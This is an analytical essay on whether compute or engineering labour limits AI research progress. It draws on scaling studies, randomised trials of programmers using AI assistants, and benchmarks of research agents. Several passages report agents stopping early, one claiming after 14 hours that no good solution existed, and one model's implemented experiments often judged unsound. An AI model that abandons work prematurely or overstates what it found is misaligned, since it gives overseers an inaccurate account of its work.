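Four GPUs running all week supply 672 GPU-hours, enough for 1.3 of the 500-GPU-hour experiments in the worked example. A student working 40 hours a week could set up two, so compute would be the slightly tighter limit even if the GPUs were always available. The estimate from Anthropic's accounts was about 21,500 GPU-hours a week per employee, roughly 30 times the student's supply, although that figure includes final training runs and the chips are newer. A student and a company engineer who run the same small experiment can therefore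 both be right when they give opposite answers about what limits them.

Two thirds of the academics rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower. Several complained of long waits. One said these could reach two or three days, and another said they grew much longer before deadlines. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that most respondents would run experiments that need more compute if they had the hardware. But they recruited respondents through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, and a survey about compute may have attracted people with complaints about it. Respondents also had little reason to mention a shortage of engineering help in a survey about hardware.

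Answers in surveys and interviews could overstate delays from GPU queues and understate those from slow engineering, because queues are easier to notice. A researcher who waits two days for a GPU knows what caused the delay. One who spends two days looking for a mistake in her own code may regard that as part of doing research, and she may never notice if her code runs at half the speed it could.

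From their own tests, Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that training Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on four A100 GPUs would take 41 days with default settings. It would take 18 days with the best combination they found of existing techniques for saving time and memory, using the same training recipe and chips. An academic who used the default settings would probably say she needed more GPUs, even though better engineering would more than double what she could do with the four she had.

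## Whether results from small experiments hold at large scale

An academic with four GPUs and a company with many thousands can both run the same small experiment. How useful the result is to either of them depends on whether a method that improves a small model also improves a large one.

Suppose the group with 64 GPUs has 20 ideas for improving a large model, and testing one idea at a realistic size takes 7,000 GPU-hours. If small runs predict large ones, the group can screen all 20 ideas in a week at 250 GPU-hours each, then spend 7,000 GPU-hours on the best one. Faster engineering would let it screen more ideas, since labour is the limit for small runs. If small runs don't predict large ones, the group has to test every idea at the realistic size, which would occupy its GPUs for 13 weeks, and faster engineering would hardly help.

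Small experiments predict large-scale results imperfectly. A small test can favour a method that fails at large scale, which wastes an expensive run. It can also reject a method that would have worked, and nobody may find out. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

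### Old and new methods at several sizes

The most direct check is to train the old and new methods at several sizes and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same result. If the old method needs ten units of compute to reach a result that the new one reaches with two, the gain is fivefold.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced after 2017. Their Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and their LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extended to the training budgets of 2017, the trend gives a ratio of about 77.

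The gains from most other changes depended little on size. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four improvements made to the Transformer since 2017, and the gain from these barely varied with size. The choice between two common rules for adjusting the parameters didn't depend much on size either. Small experiments should be a good guide to such changes, but most of these changes saved less than half the compute.

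The gains from the changes also overlapped: multiplying the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured one at a time predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. This partly supports Ruthenis's point that improvements have to fit with the rest of the system, since an engineer who tests each change alone will overestimate their combined gain.

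For a training run of about 10^22 arithmetic operations, typical of notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. At 10^16 operations, the gain might be only 20-fold. Two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the larger figure on a logarithmic scale. However, Epoch AI notes that the method extrapolates from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's scaling slopes were up to 25 per cent smaller or larger, the estimate would range from 485 to 35,860. The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is much stronger than the evidence for how large it becomes.

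The other scale-dependent change corrected bad advice from small experiments. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most additional compute to enlarge models and the rest to train them on more data. Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained Chinchilla, later found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, this correction saves little compute at 10^20 operations but gives a 3.7-fold gain in compute efficiency at the 2023 scale. Later researchers attributed the error partly to the small models Kaplan and colleagues had used, and partly to uncounted parameters and a badly chosen training schedule. More careful engineering could have avoided some of the error without larger runs.

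*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods at two larger sizes. A gain below 1 means the method wasted compute.

| Method | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
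| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention, layer normalisation and rotary embeddings together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Multi-query and sparse attention simplify the part of a Transformer that relates words to one another. Both did badly in the smaller model and made roughly no difference in the larger one, which Sanderson and colleagues take as a sign that these methods need scale. The researchers call the other methods compute-independent, but the combined gain from those methods nearly halved in the larger model. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend in either direction. The sparse attention result at the larger size also looks wrong, because the error was lower than the unmodified model's, which should give a gain above 1 by their definition.

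Henry Josephson, one of the paper's authors, drew a stronger conclusion for Epoch AI in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), attributing perhaps 99 per cent of the historical gain to methods that need large amounts of compute. That figure comes mainly from published results, not from the experiments in the table. It also depends on how the gains are counted. Since gains multiply, it makes more sense to compare their logarithms, which gives a share of about 86 to 89 per cent on the paper's own estimates, close to Gundlach and colleagues' figure.

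Neither group tested training data experimentally. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports an experiment that combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, using 10^17 to 10^19 operations per run. At the largest budget, better data gave a 12-fold gain on a set of fairly easy benchmarks, and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. The gains overlapped here too, since the joint improvement was about 15-fold, less than the 44-fold obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

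This result could favour the labour view. Greenblatt remarked that automated researchers could seemingly achieve much of the progress in data by trying different data and measuring the results. But the gains from data may shrink in large models, because they can absorb a lot of mediocre text and would have to train on a heavily filtered collection many times. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study in which filtering helped at small scale but became counterproductive with enough compute.

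None of these experiments covers reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that has produced much of the recent progress in AI. Ruthenis thought it would fail on a model as weak as GPT-2. Forethought also expects the benefits of reinforcement learning to depend strongly on scale, but says that nobody has measured the relationship cleanly.

### A gain that a small test would miss

Gundlach and colleagues' measurements illustrate how a small test might miss a valuable method. They measured loss, a model's error in predicting text, and subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no training can remove. The remainder was proportional to C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for Transformers, where C is the number of operations. It therefore fell proportionally faster for Transformers as C grew, so a small test could understate their advantage at large scale.

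Suppose a new method has the Transformer's slope and an old one has the LSTM's. To match an old model trained with C operations, the new method needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or about C^0.72. The gain, which is the old method's compute divided by the new method's, is therefore proportional to C^0.28 and nearly doubles each time C grows tenfold. Suppose also that the gain is only 1.1 at 10^16 operations.

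| Operations used by the old method | Gain | Reduction in removable loss at equal compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.1 | 1% |
| 10^18 | 4.0 | 12% |
| 10^20 | 14 | 22% |
| 10^22 | 52 | 31% |

At 10^16 operations, the new method lowers the loss by only about 0.03, from roughly 5.3, and a poor choice of settings could easily hide a difference that small. Gundlach and colleagues trained a small LSTM with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, using the settings an earlier study had recommended. Its best loss was 6.5, compared with 5.9 without dropout, a gap about 20 times the new method's advantage. Researchers have had years to tune the old method, so a new one may look worse at first even if it is better.

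In this example, a slightly larger test would reveal the gain cheaply. An H100, a common Nvidia chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so at 40 per cent of that speed a run of 10^18 operations takes about 40 minutes. But if the new method overtook the old one only at 10^22 operations, each run at that size would need about 7,000 GPU-hours and cost $14,000.

Researchers can also train models at several small sizes and see whether the gain grows with size. Gundlach and colleagues' final experiments took three days on eight GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, about as much as the single experiment in the first worked example. But the method requires many runs. For each design, they did 88 short tuning runs to try eight learning rates (which set how far the parameters move at each step) at 11 sizes. Cheap engineering labour would make such careful small-scale work more practical, but it can't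 guarantee that the trend will continue at larger sizes.

More compute can also make up for some lack of research taste. Forethought notes that if nobody had yet invented the Transformer, a researcher who built even a bad version at today's scale would see it beat an LSTM by a wide margin. One working with tiny models would need more skill, or more faith in the idea, to pursue it.

### What past innovations cost to develop

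Discovering a method whose gain grows with scale doesn't necessarily require a large experiment. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used in the papers that introduced them. Researchers limited to the compute that trained GPT-2, or to eight H100s, could have developed about half of them.

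The Transformer was among the advances that needed little compute. All the models in the original paper used about 4 × 10^19 operations and ran on one machine with eight GPUs. A single H100 at 40 per cent of its full speed could now do that work in 28 hours. One rival translation system of the time used 30 times as many operations, by Sanderson and colleagues' figures. Josephson says the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, but the Transformer's development did not.

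Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation to test, because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently. Some still required many chips at once. For example, testing ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's memory among processors, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

Barnett counts only what researchers reported in the papers that introduced each method. He leaves out failed attempts and most later tests of whether a method works in larger models. Companies also keep many innovations secret. His figures suggest that small experiments can produce important ideas, but they provide little evidence about the resources needed to find out which ideas to trust. He also gives every innovation equal weight, whether it saved 5 per cent of training compute or 95 per cent.

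### Do near-frontier runs set the pace?

The near-frontier argument is that small experiments matter little because only runs close to the largest size can establish whether a method works. Such a run might use 1 per cent of a company's compute, so the company could run at most 100 at a time, however many engineers it had. Forethought cites a figure of around 10^26 operations for the largest current training runs. A run one hundredth of that size would take about 700,000 GPU-hours on H100s and cost $1.4 million. Reducing the engineering time from 20 hours to two would not noticeably change the total cost.

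Davidson replies in a note for Forethought that researchers may be able to extrapolate from runs that use smaller and smaller shares of a company's compute. He also argues that near-frontier runs have become much rarer over the past decade, because the largest runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. If progress in algorithms depended on the number of these runs, it should have slowed, but he says it hasn't.

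Barnett's figures support the first answer. The compute used to develop new methods, excluding those that needed almost none, grew 2.5-fold a year, while the training budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold, according to estimates that Gundlach and colleagues cite. At these rates, a typical innovation's experiments would shrink about 125-fold relative to those budgets over ten years. Even with growth at the top of Barnett's 95 per cent range, they would shrink about sevenfold. But his figures mostly leave out the much larger runs that some of those innovations may have needed later to confirm them.

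The second answer is weaker, because its premise may not hold for the companies that do most of this research. Davidson has written elsewhere that the size of near-frontier experiments grew about as fast as compute inputs, roughly fourfold a year. A leading company could then run about as many of these experiments as before, so one might expect steady progress if they did determine its pace. A sceptic would still have to explain why progress didn't slow as ideas became harder to find, although the growing number of researchers is one explanation.

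It is also hard to tell whether progress slowed. Epoch AI's review of the estimates finds that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls several-fold each year, but the error ranges run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Some estimates assume a constant rate, so they can't detect a slowdown. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that two of the commonly quoted rates are misleading measures of training efficiency.

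If the best methods are scale-dependent, measured progress can continue without new discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same improved design. The series appears to gain 63 per cent in efficiency each year when compared with LSTMs, because the models are growing, but it gains nothing after the initial twofold improvement when compared with ordinary Transformers. A steady historical rate of progress therefore doesn't show that researchers kept making discoveries at the same pace with fewer near-frontier runs.

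Josephson objects to Davidson's reply for a different reason. He thinks leading companies can learn enough from experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s. These experiments are small next to the companies' largest runs but would have been enormous a few years ago. A week on 100 H100s provides about 2 × 10^22 operations for $34,000, so a company could run about 40 such experiments for the price of the $1.4 million run. If he is right, companies have much more room to use extra engineering labour than the near-frontier argument implies, though an academic with four GPUs does not. Counting only near-frontier runs, as Whitfill and Wu did in their second regression, would then understate how many useful experiments a company can afford.

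### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, propose experiments to answer these questions. In one, experimenters could randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare how much each group improved its algorithms. Other experiments would test whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones, and measure how much of past progress came from better data.

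Researchers have tried small versions of two of these proposals. Gundlach and colleagues tested how gains change with scale, and an experiment reported by Dwarkesh Podcast separated the effects of data from those of training recipes. Both used models much smaller than current frontier models. No published study appears to have randomised researchers' compute budgets, and Epoch AI's later article still lists the study of researchers who are short of compute as future work.

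A randomised trial would show how researchers adapt to having less compute, which Barnett's catalogue can't. He counts the past innovations that a limit on compute would have ruled out, but researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and perhaps pursue different ideas. If they still found methods nearly as good as those of better-equipped teams, compute would matter less than researchers' requests for more of it suggest.

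The methods would also have to be tested at a scale beyond any team's budget during the trial. Otherwise, teams with small budgets might win with methods that only help small models. At 10^24 operations, testing the best method from each of 20 teams would cost about $28 million in compute alone. Using AI agents instead of human teams, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest for a similar trial, would reduce the cost of labour but not the cost of those final runs.

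## Trials of AI assistants on programming and machine learning tasks

People are poor judges of how much time AI assistants save them, so the most reliable evidence comes from trials that randomly assign when they can use AI.

### Randomised trials with programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 jobs, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, on open-source projects they already contributed to. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each job. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers reported how long each job took, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

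Tasks took an average of 19 per cent longer when programmers could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Outside experts had predicted larger cuts, with economists forecasting 39 per cent and machine learning researchers 38 per cent.

The programmers chose the jobs before the draw, so AI couldn't change what counted as a job. Earlier field studies had found gains of 14 to 51 per cent, but they used measures such as lines of code or submitted changes, which AI can increase without getting more done. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, reports that ten programmers who completed jobs both with and without AI in this trial added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines of code per job when they could use it. Judged by lines of code, they would have seemed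 more productive with AI. Counting experiments carries the same risk, since an assistant could split one comparison into three or launch runs that nobody needs.

The slowdown may not apply to machine learning experiments. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects had strict standards and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Only 44 per cent of the programmers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting. An engineer who writes a one-off comparison of two training runs usually works with less code and has fewer reviewers to satisfy, so AI might have helped her even in early 2025.

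METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. The returning programmers took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the new ones took 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9 per cent slowdown.

METR considers these results unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the participants said they had not submitted tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Participants who ran several AI agents at once had trouble estimating how long each task took.

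One participant admitted avoiding jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose a programmer has two jobs like that and eight others that take two hours either way. AI would reduce her total from 56 hours to 20, but if she withholds the two long jobs from the trial, it will find no effect. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. But she might never have done the two long jobs by hand, in which case the 36-hour saving overstates AI's value to her.

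Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, 71 of them researchers, about how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was three times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how METR worded the value question.

METR doubts that the gains were as large as people reported. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed replied. Its own staff, who knew how badly programmers had misjudged themselves in the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more measures. METR could check the published work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Respondents put their gain in March 2025, during the trial that found a slowdown, at 1.3 times, although the two studies covered different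 people.

METR (2026) also tried to estimate time savings in actual work, using 5,305 transcripts of sessions that seven of its technical staff had with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model estimated how long an engineer would have needed for each job without AI, and METR compared this with the time its staff had spent. AI appeared to make these jobs about 1.5 to 13 times as fast. The method covers only jobs for which staff chose to use the agent, so it leaves out work they thought AI would do badly.

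The table applies some of these estimates to the group in the first worked example, which has 400 engineer-hours and 10,752 GPU-hours a week. It assumes that the AI assistant affects all 20 hours of engineering in an experiment equally, and ignores the compute the assistant uses.

| Estimate | Engineer-hours per experiment | Weekly throughput at 250 GPU-hours each | Weekly throughput at 500 GPU-hours each |
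|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| First trial: 19% longer | 23.8 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| Second trial, new participants: 4% shorter | 19.2 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| Second trial, returning participants: 18% shorter | 16.4 | 24.4 | 21.5 |
| Survey: three times as fast | 6.7 | 43 | 21.5 |

For the smaller experiments, throughput more than doubles if the survey is right, but barely changes if the new participants in the second trial are typical. For the larger experiments, an 18 per cent saving is enough to bring the group to the limit of its GPUs, so a threefold speed-up would not increase throughput further.

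### Agents and experts with the same compute

Trials with programmers measure hours of work, but they don't show what people or agents could achieve with a given number of processors. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning engineering problems published in 2024, compared agents with human experts under equal time limits. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), agents from 2024 and 2025 did better than experts on AI research tasks under short time limits and worse under long ones. In early 2025 the best agent scored 27 per cent at replicating a subset of machine learning papers, while people scored 41 per cent.

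These results are out of date for engineering. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can rerun published studies from their code. In September 2024 the best agent scored about 21.5 per cent on its hardest part. By December 2025 the best score was 95.5 per cent, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports in *Automating AI Research*.

Many tests still set time limits, even though these favour whoever codes fastest, because quick coding leaves time for more attempts. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), for example, gives seven recent models 2 to 12 hours on each of 36 tasks, and an automatic checker compares the result with an expert's solution. An agent can do well on such a test by engineering quickly, choosing experiments well, or both.

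*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated designing experiments from implementing them. A person or a model described experiments in words, and the same coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, implemented all of them. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours within a 120-hour period. The eight tasks included choosing training data for a language model and modelling human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task served as the standard. Each of twenty models then generally made six attempts at each task.

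The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needed / GPU-hours the model needed

The compute multiplier compares the model with the best expert at the lower of their final scores. If the expert finishes with that score after 40 GPU-hours and the model reaches it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had an average multiplier of 2.30, so it typically matched the best expert with less than half the compute. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because the multiplier varied greatly between tasks. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5, including GPU time, and $9,123 for an expert, mostly pay at $119 an hour.

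These results support Ruthenis's view that research taste is valuable. Everyone used the same coding agent and GPU, yet the experts needed only about 7 per cent of the compute budget to match the final results of OpenAI's 2024 model o1. Choosing experiments badly can therefore waste far more compute than most engineers could save by improving code. But Ruthenis also expected AI to speed up the engineering and not the thinking, whereas the newest model tested chose experiments better than the experts did.

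The tasks were convenient ones. Each fitted on one GPU and had a clear score that usually took less than ten minutes to compute, and nobody had to decide which problem was worth solving. In a variant of four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the models, which then had to build their own tests. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. The experts had been able to see the score as they worked, so hiding it might have lowered their results too.

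Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, but their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months. One possible reason for the difference is that scores rise slowly late in an attempt, so a slightly better result can correspond to many GPU-hours saved.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested, on a small scale, how far thinking can replace compute. They made Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens (word fragments) or the current run had finished. It searched the literature more widely, predicted results in advance and set conditions for stopping a run early. Its compute efficiency rose 1.38-fold, at a 53 per cent higher cost. The confidence interval is 0.86 to 2.18, so the result is consistent with no gain, but efficiency also rose with the amount of thinking across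 the lower settings. Labour and compute look at least partly substitutable here, as Davidson expected when he argued that researchers with more time would design each experiment more carefully.

### Agents with a score to improve

Anthropic regularly gives its models a program that trains a small language model using only CPUs and asks them to make it run as fast as possible. Clark reports that Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast on average in May 2025. Opus 4.5 made it 16.5 times as fast in November, Opus 4.6 30 times in February 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview 52 times in April. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Clark doesn't give the number of runs, the token cost or the speedup a person could achieve with more time.

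A large speed-up on unoptimised code is poor evidence of what is possible on code that specialists have already improved. Shanghai AI Laboratory's rewrite of its training software made training only about 16 per cent faster. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose programs and an automatic test selects the best, cut training time for the company's Gemini models by 1 per cent. At two dollars per GPU-hour, saving 1 per cent of a 700,000 GPU-hour run is worth about $14,000. That would pay for some engineering, but it would hardly change the number of experiments a company can run.

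In Karpathy's autoresearch project, released in March 2026, an agent repeatedly changes the training code of a small Transformer, trains the model briefly on one GPU and checks whether the score has improved. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists this project and AlphaEvolve among many that have an automatic score, but doesn't give the GPU-hours, token costs or human hours for either.

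Even with a score to aim for, agents compare less well with humans on problems that companies have put a lot of human effort into. On PostTrainBench, an agent gets a small language model that has had only its first stage of training and tries to raise its scores on a set of tests. By April 2026 the best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the developers' own versions of the models. Kirgis and colleagues note that the PostTrainBench team had to prompt OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time ran out.

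Anthropic has also had a team of agents work on the safety problem of training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. A researcher gave them a direction, and they found methods that beat the company's own baseline. Clark says the work was fairly small in scale and the methods did not yet carry over to a production model. He does not report GPU-hours or costs.

### Agents that run whole projects

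Kirgis and colleagues gave agents problems that had no automatic score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 to write a paper on each. One question was whether an AI model's "personality" can be broken down into separately adjustable traits. The other was how to detect when a certain kind of model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. Each agent had six days, GPUs and $3,000 to spend on the language model. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

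The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty GPU setups, ran hundreds of experiments and used hundreds of GPU-hours. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The staff stepped in three times, to fix a fault in the agent software, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for a more readable draft.

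Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of two and one out of six. They thought the agents had started with sensible ideas but tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked data and gave up too soon. One agent had planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other had rejected six approaches after 14 hours, with 110 left, and claimed that no good solution existed. Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000 budget.

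The agents could have run larger tests but didn't, so poor research taste, rather than a shortage of engineering labour or compute, limited their results. Kirgis and colleagues saw similar failures when they repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, except that this agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of the money trying out ideas and had little left to test the one it chose.

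Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Newer models might do better, since Opus 5.5 had a compute multiplier of 2.30 on TasteVal, against 0.84 for Opus 4.8. But on TasteVal the researcher always had a score to aim for, whereas the agents in this study failed mainly at judging for themselves whether their results were good enough.

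Cheaper systems also produce complete papers. Sakana AI's agent system, AI Scientist-v2, wrote three papers for a workshop in 2025, and one scored high enough for acceptance. *NanoResearch* (2026) reports that its system costs an average of about $6 per topic to run, including $3.75 for the language model. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents each had up to 1,000 GPU-hours to train a model, and people then rated the models. The table compares the resources in these studies.

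| Study | Runs | GPU-hours per run | Cost per run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn (Opus 5.5) | 42 | up to 40 | $282, including GPUs | Matched the best experts with less than half their compute |
| Kirgis and colleagues (Opus 4.8) | 2 | hundreds | just over $1,000 and about $1,200, without GPUs | Reviewers rejected both papers |
| *RSI Arena* | 10 agents | 19 for one agent, about 1,000 for several | $288 for GPT-6 Astra, without GPUs | Agents that used more GPU-hours didn't train better models |
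| *NanoResearch* (AI Scientist-v2) | average per topic | 1.15 | $6.04, including GPUs | A complete paper |

The costs exclude pay for the people who prepared and checked the work. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that designing and building each of their tasks took 30 hours. Kirgis and colleagues say that a careful review takes an expert days, but they don't report the total hours. At Anthropic's average staff cost of about $620 an hour, two days of reviewing would cost about $10,000, several times the language model cost for either agent.

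Such different budgets also make failures hard to compare. *ResearchGym* (2026) allows each agent 12 hours and $10 for the language model, one three-hundredth of the money that Kirgis and colleagues offered. An agent may fail there simply because it runs out of money, which was clearly not why the two Opus 4.8 agents failed.

### More experiments or better ones

In *rTaste* (2026), agents proposed small experiments in sets of five, and two other agents implemented them. The implementing agents completed 397 of 415 experiments on the first attempt, and the median experiment took 12 minutes. When a single agent made the proposals, a set cost $15.31 on average, so $100 paid for about 33 experiments. About 13 of these were sound, valuable and new. Teams of agents cost more, and $100 paid for only 11 such experiments.

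Even so, $100 for 13 useful experiments is far less than the $12,400 of labour in the worked example at Anthropic's average staff cost. The 13 experiments were much smaller, though. Auditors also judged 18 per cent of the experiments that Claude Opus 5.5 implemented to be unsound, compared with 3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

Jaffe and Sherburn report the clearest case of more runs without better results. They repeated their test with Opus 4.8 doing its own coding instead of describing experiments to a separate coding agent. With the same limit of 40 GPU-hours, it carried out about three times as many training runs, but its compute multiplier was 0.80, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.84 it had achieved with the separate agent. Each attempt cost about half as much, $101 instead of $190.

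Using more compute didn't guarantee better results in *RSI Arena*. Among its ten agents, those that used more GPU-hours tended to get slightly lower human ratings (a correlation of −0.21), and GPU-hours had almost no relationship with progress on benchmarks. Gemini 3.8 Flash used only 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred its model to two that other agents had trained with about 1,000. This is weak evidence about the value of compute, because there were only ten agents and they differed in ability. The same agent might still have done better with more GPU-hours.

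Jaffe and Sherburn's study produced no fundamentally new methods. The researchers used another model to search the literature, classified 540 of the models' final submissions, and found that every component had appeared before. The same was true of the experts' submissions. Most of the more successful submissions combined known methods, and this kind of work benefits from trying many combinations quickly. It is hard to say how much the lack of new methods limits progress, since 40 GPU-hours is little time to invent something, and many past improvements in machine learning were also modest adaptations.

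Agents could also use extra runs to check their results. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point, so some of its apparent improvements could have been due to chance. A repeat needs almost no engineering, because the code already exists, but it needs as much compute as the original. If the group in the worked example ran each of its 500-GPU-hour experiments three times, compute would limit it to about seven experiments a week.

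## Speed-ups measured inside companies

A trial measures how quickly people or agents finish chosen tasks, usually within days. AI companies can follow their whole workforce for months, because they keep records of the code their staff write and the experiments they run. But nearly all published figures are self-reported, and outsiders can rarely check them. The companies also have conflicting incentives. Claims of rapid progress may please investors, but Anthropic has a reason not to exaggerate, because it treats an AI-driven doubling of its pace of progress as a threshold in its safety assessments.

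### From code to researcher uplift

In the second quarter of 2026, engineers at Anthropic merged eight times as much code into the company's shared codebase per person per day as before 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the merged code in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

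Kwa worked out what eight times as much code would mean for a researcher's total output. He starts with a Cobb-Douglas function, but its inputs are two kinds of work that a researcher does, not labour and compute:

Y = N^b × R^(1 − b)

Here N is the amount of code she produces, R is the amount of other work she does (such as planning, reading results and writing), and b is the share of her time she spent coding before AI.

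Suppose AI lets her write g times as much code per hour and doesn't help with anything else. Under this function, she gets the most done if she still spends the share b of her time on code. Each hour now yields more code, but an extra line is worth less because she already has so much, and the two effects cancel. Her total code therefore rises by the same factor as her speed, so the measured increase, M, equals g. She spends as long as before on other work, so R stays the same. Researcher uplift, U, is therefore:

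U = [(MN)^b × R^(1 − b)] / [N^b × R^(1 − b)] = M^b

With M = 8 and b = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

When half the work goes eight times faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of only 1.8 times. The law assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same mix of work, whereas Kwa allows her to write more code for each idea, for instance to test it more thoroughly. With a fixed mix, she could at most double her code output, because the other half of the job would still take as long. An eightfold increase in code therefore means that the mix has changed, provided the new lines are as useful as the old ones.

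The result depends heavily on b, the share of researchers' time that coding took up before AI. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. The same formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if the share was 30 per cent and 4.3 if it was 70 per cent.

### Why the elasticity hardly matters

Kwa then replaces the Cobb-Douglas function with the CES formula, which allows coding and other work to be complements or substitutes. The elasticity σ now describes how well extra code can make up for less planning or analysis, and does not involve compute. For each value of σ, he calculates how much faster coding must have become to produce eight times as much code.

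| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 0.7 | 12.5 | 32% | 2.80 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 70% | 2.86 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

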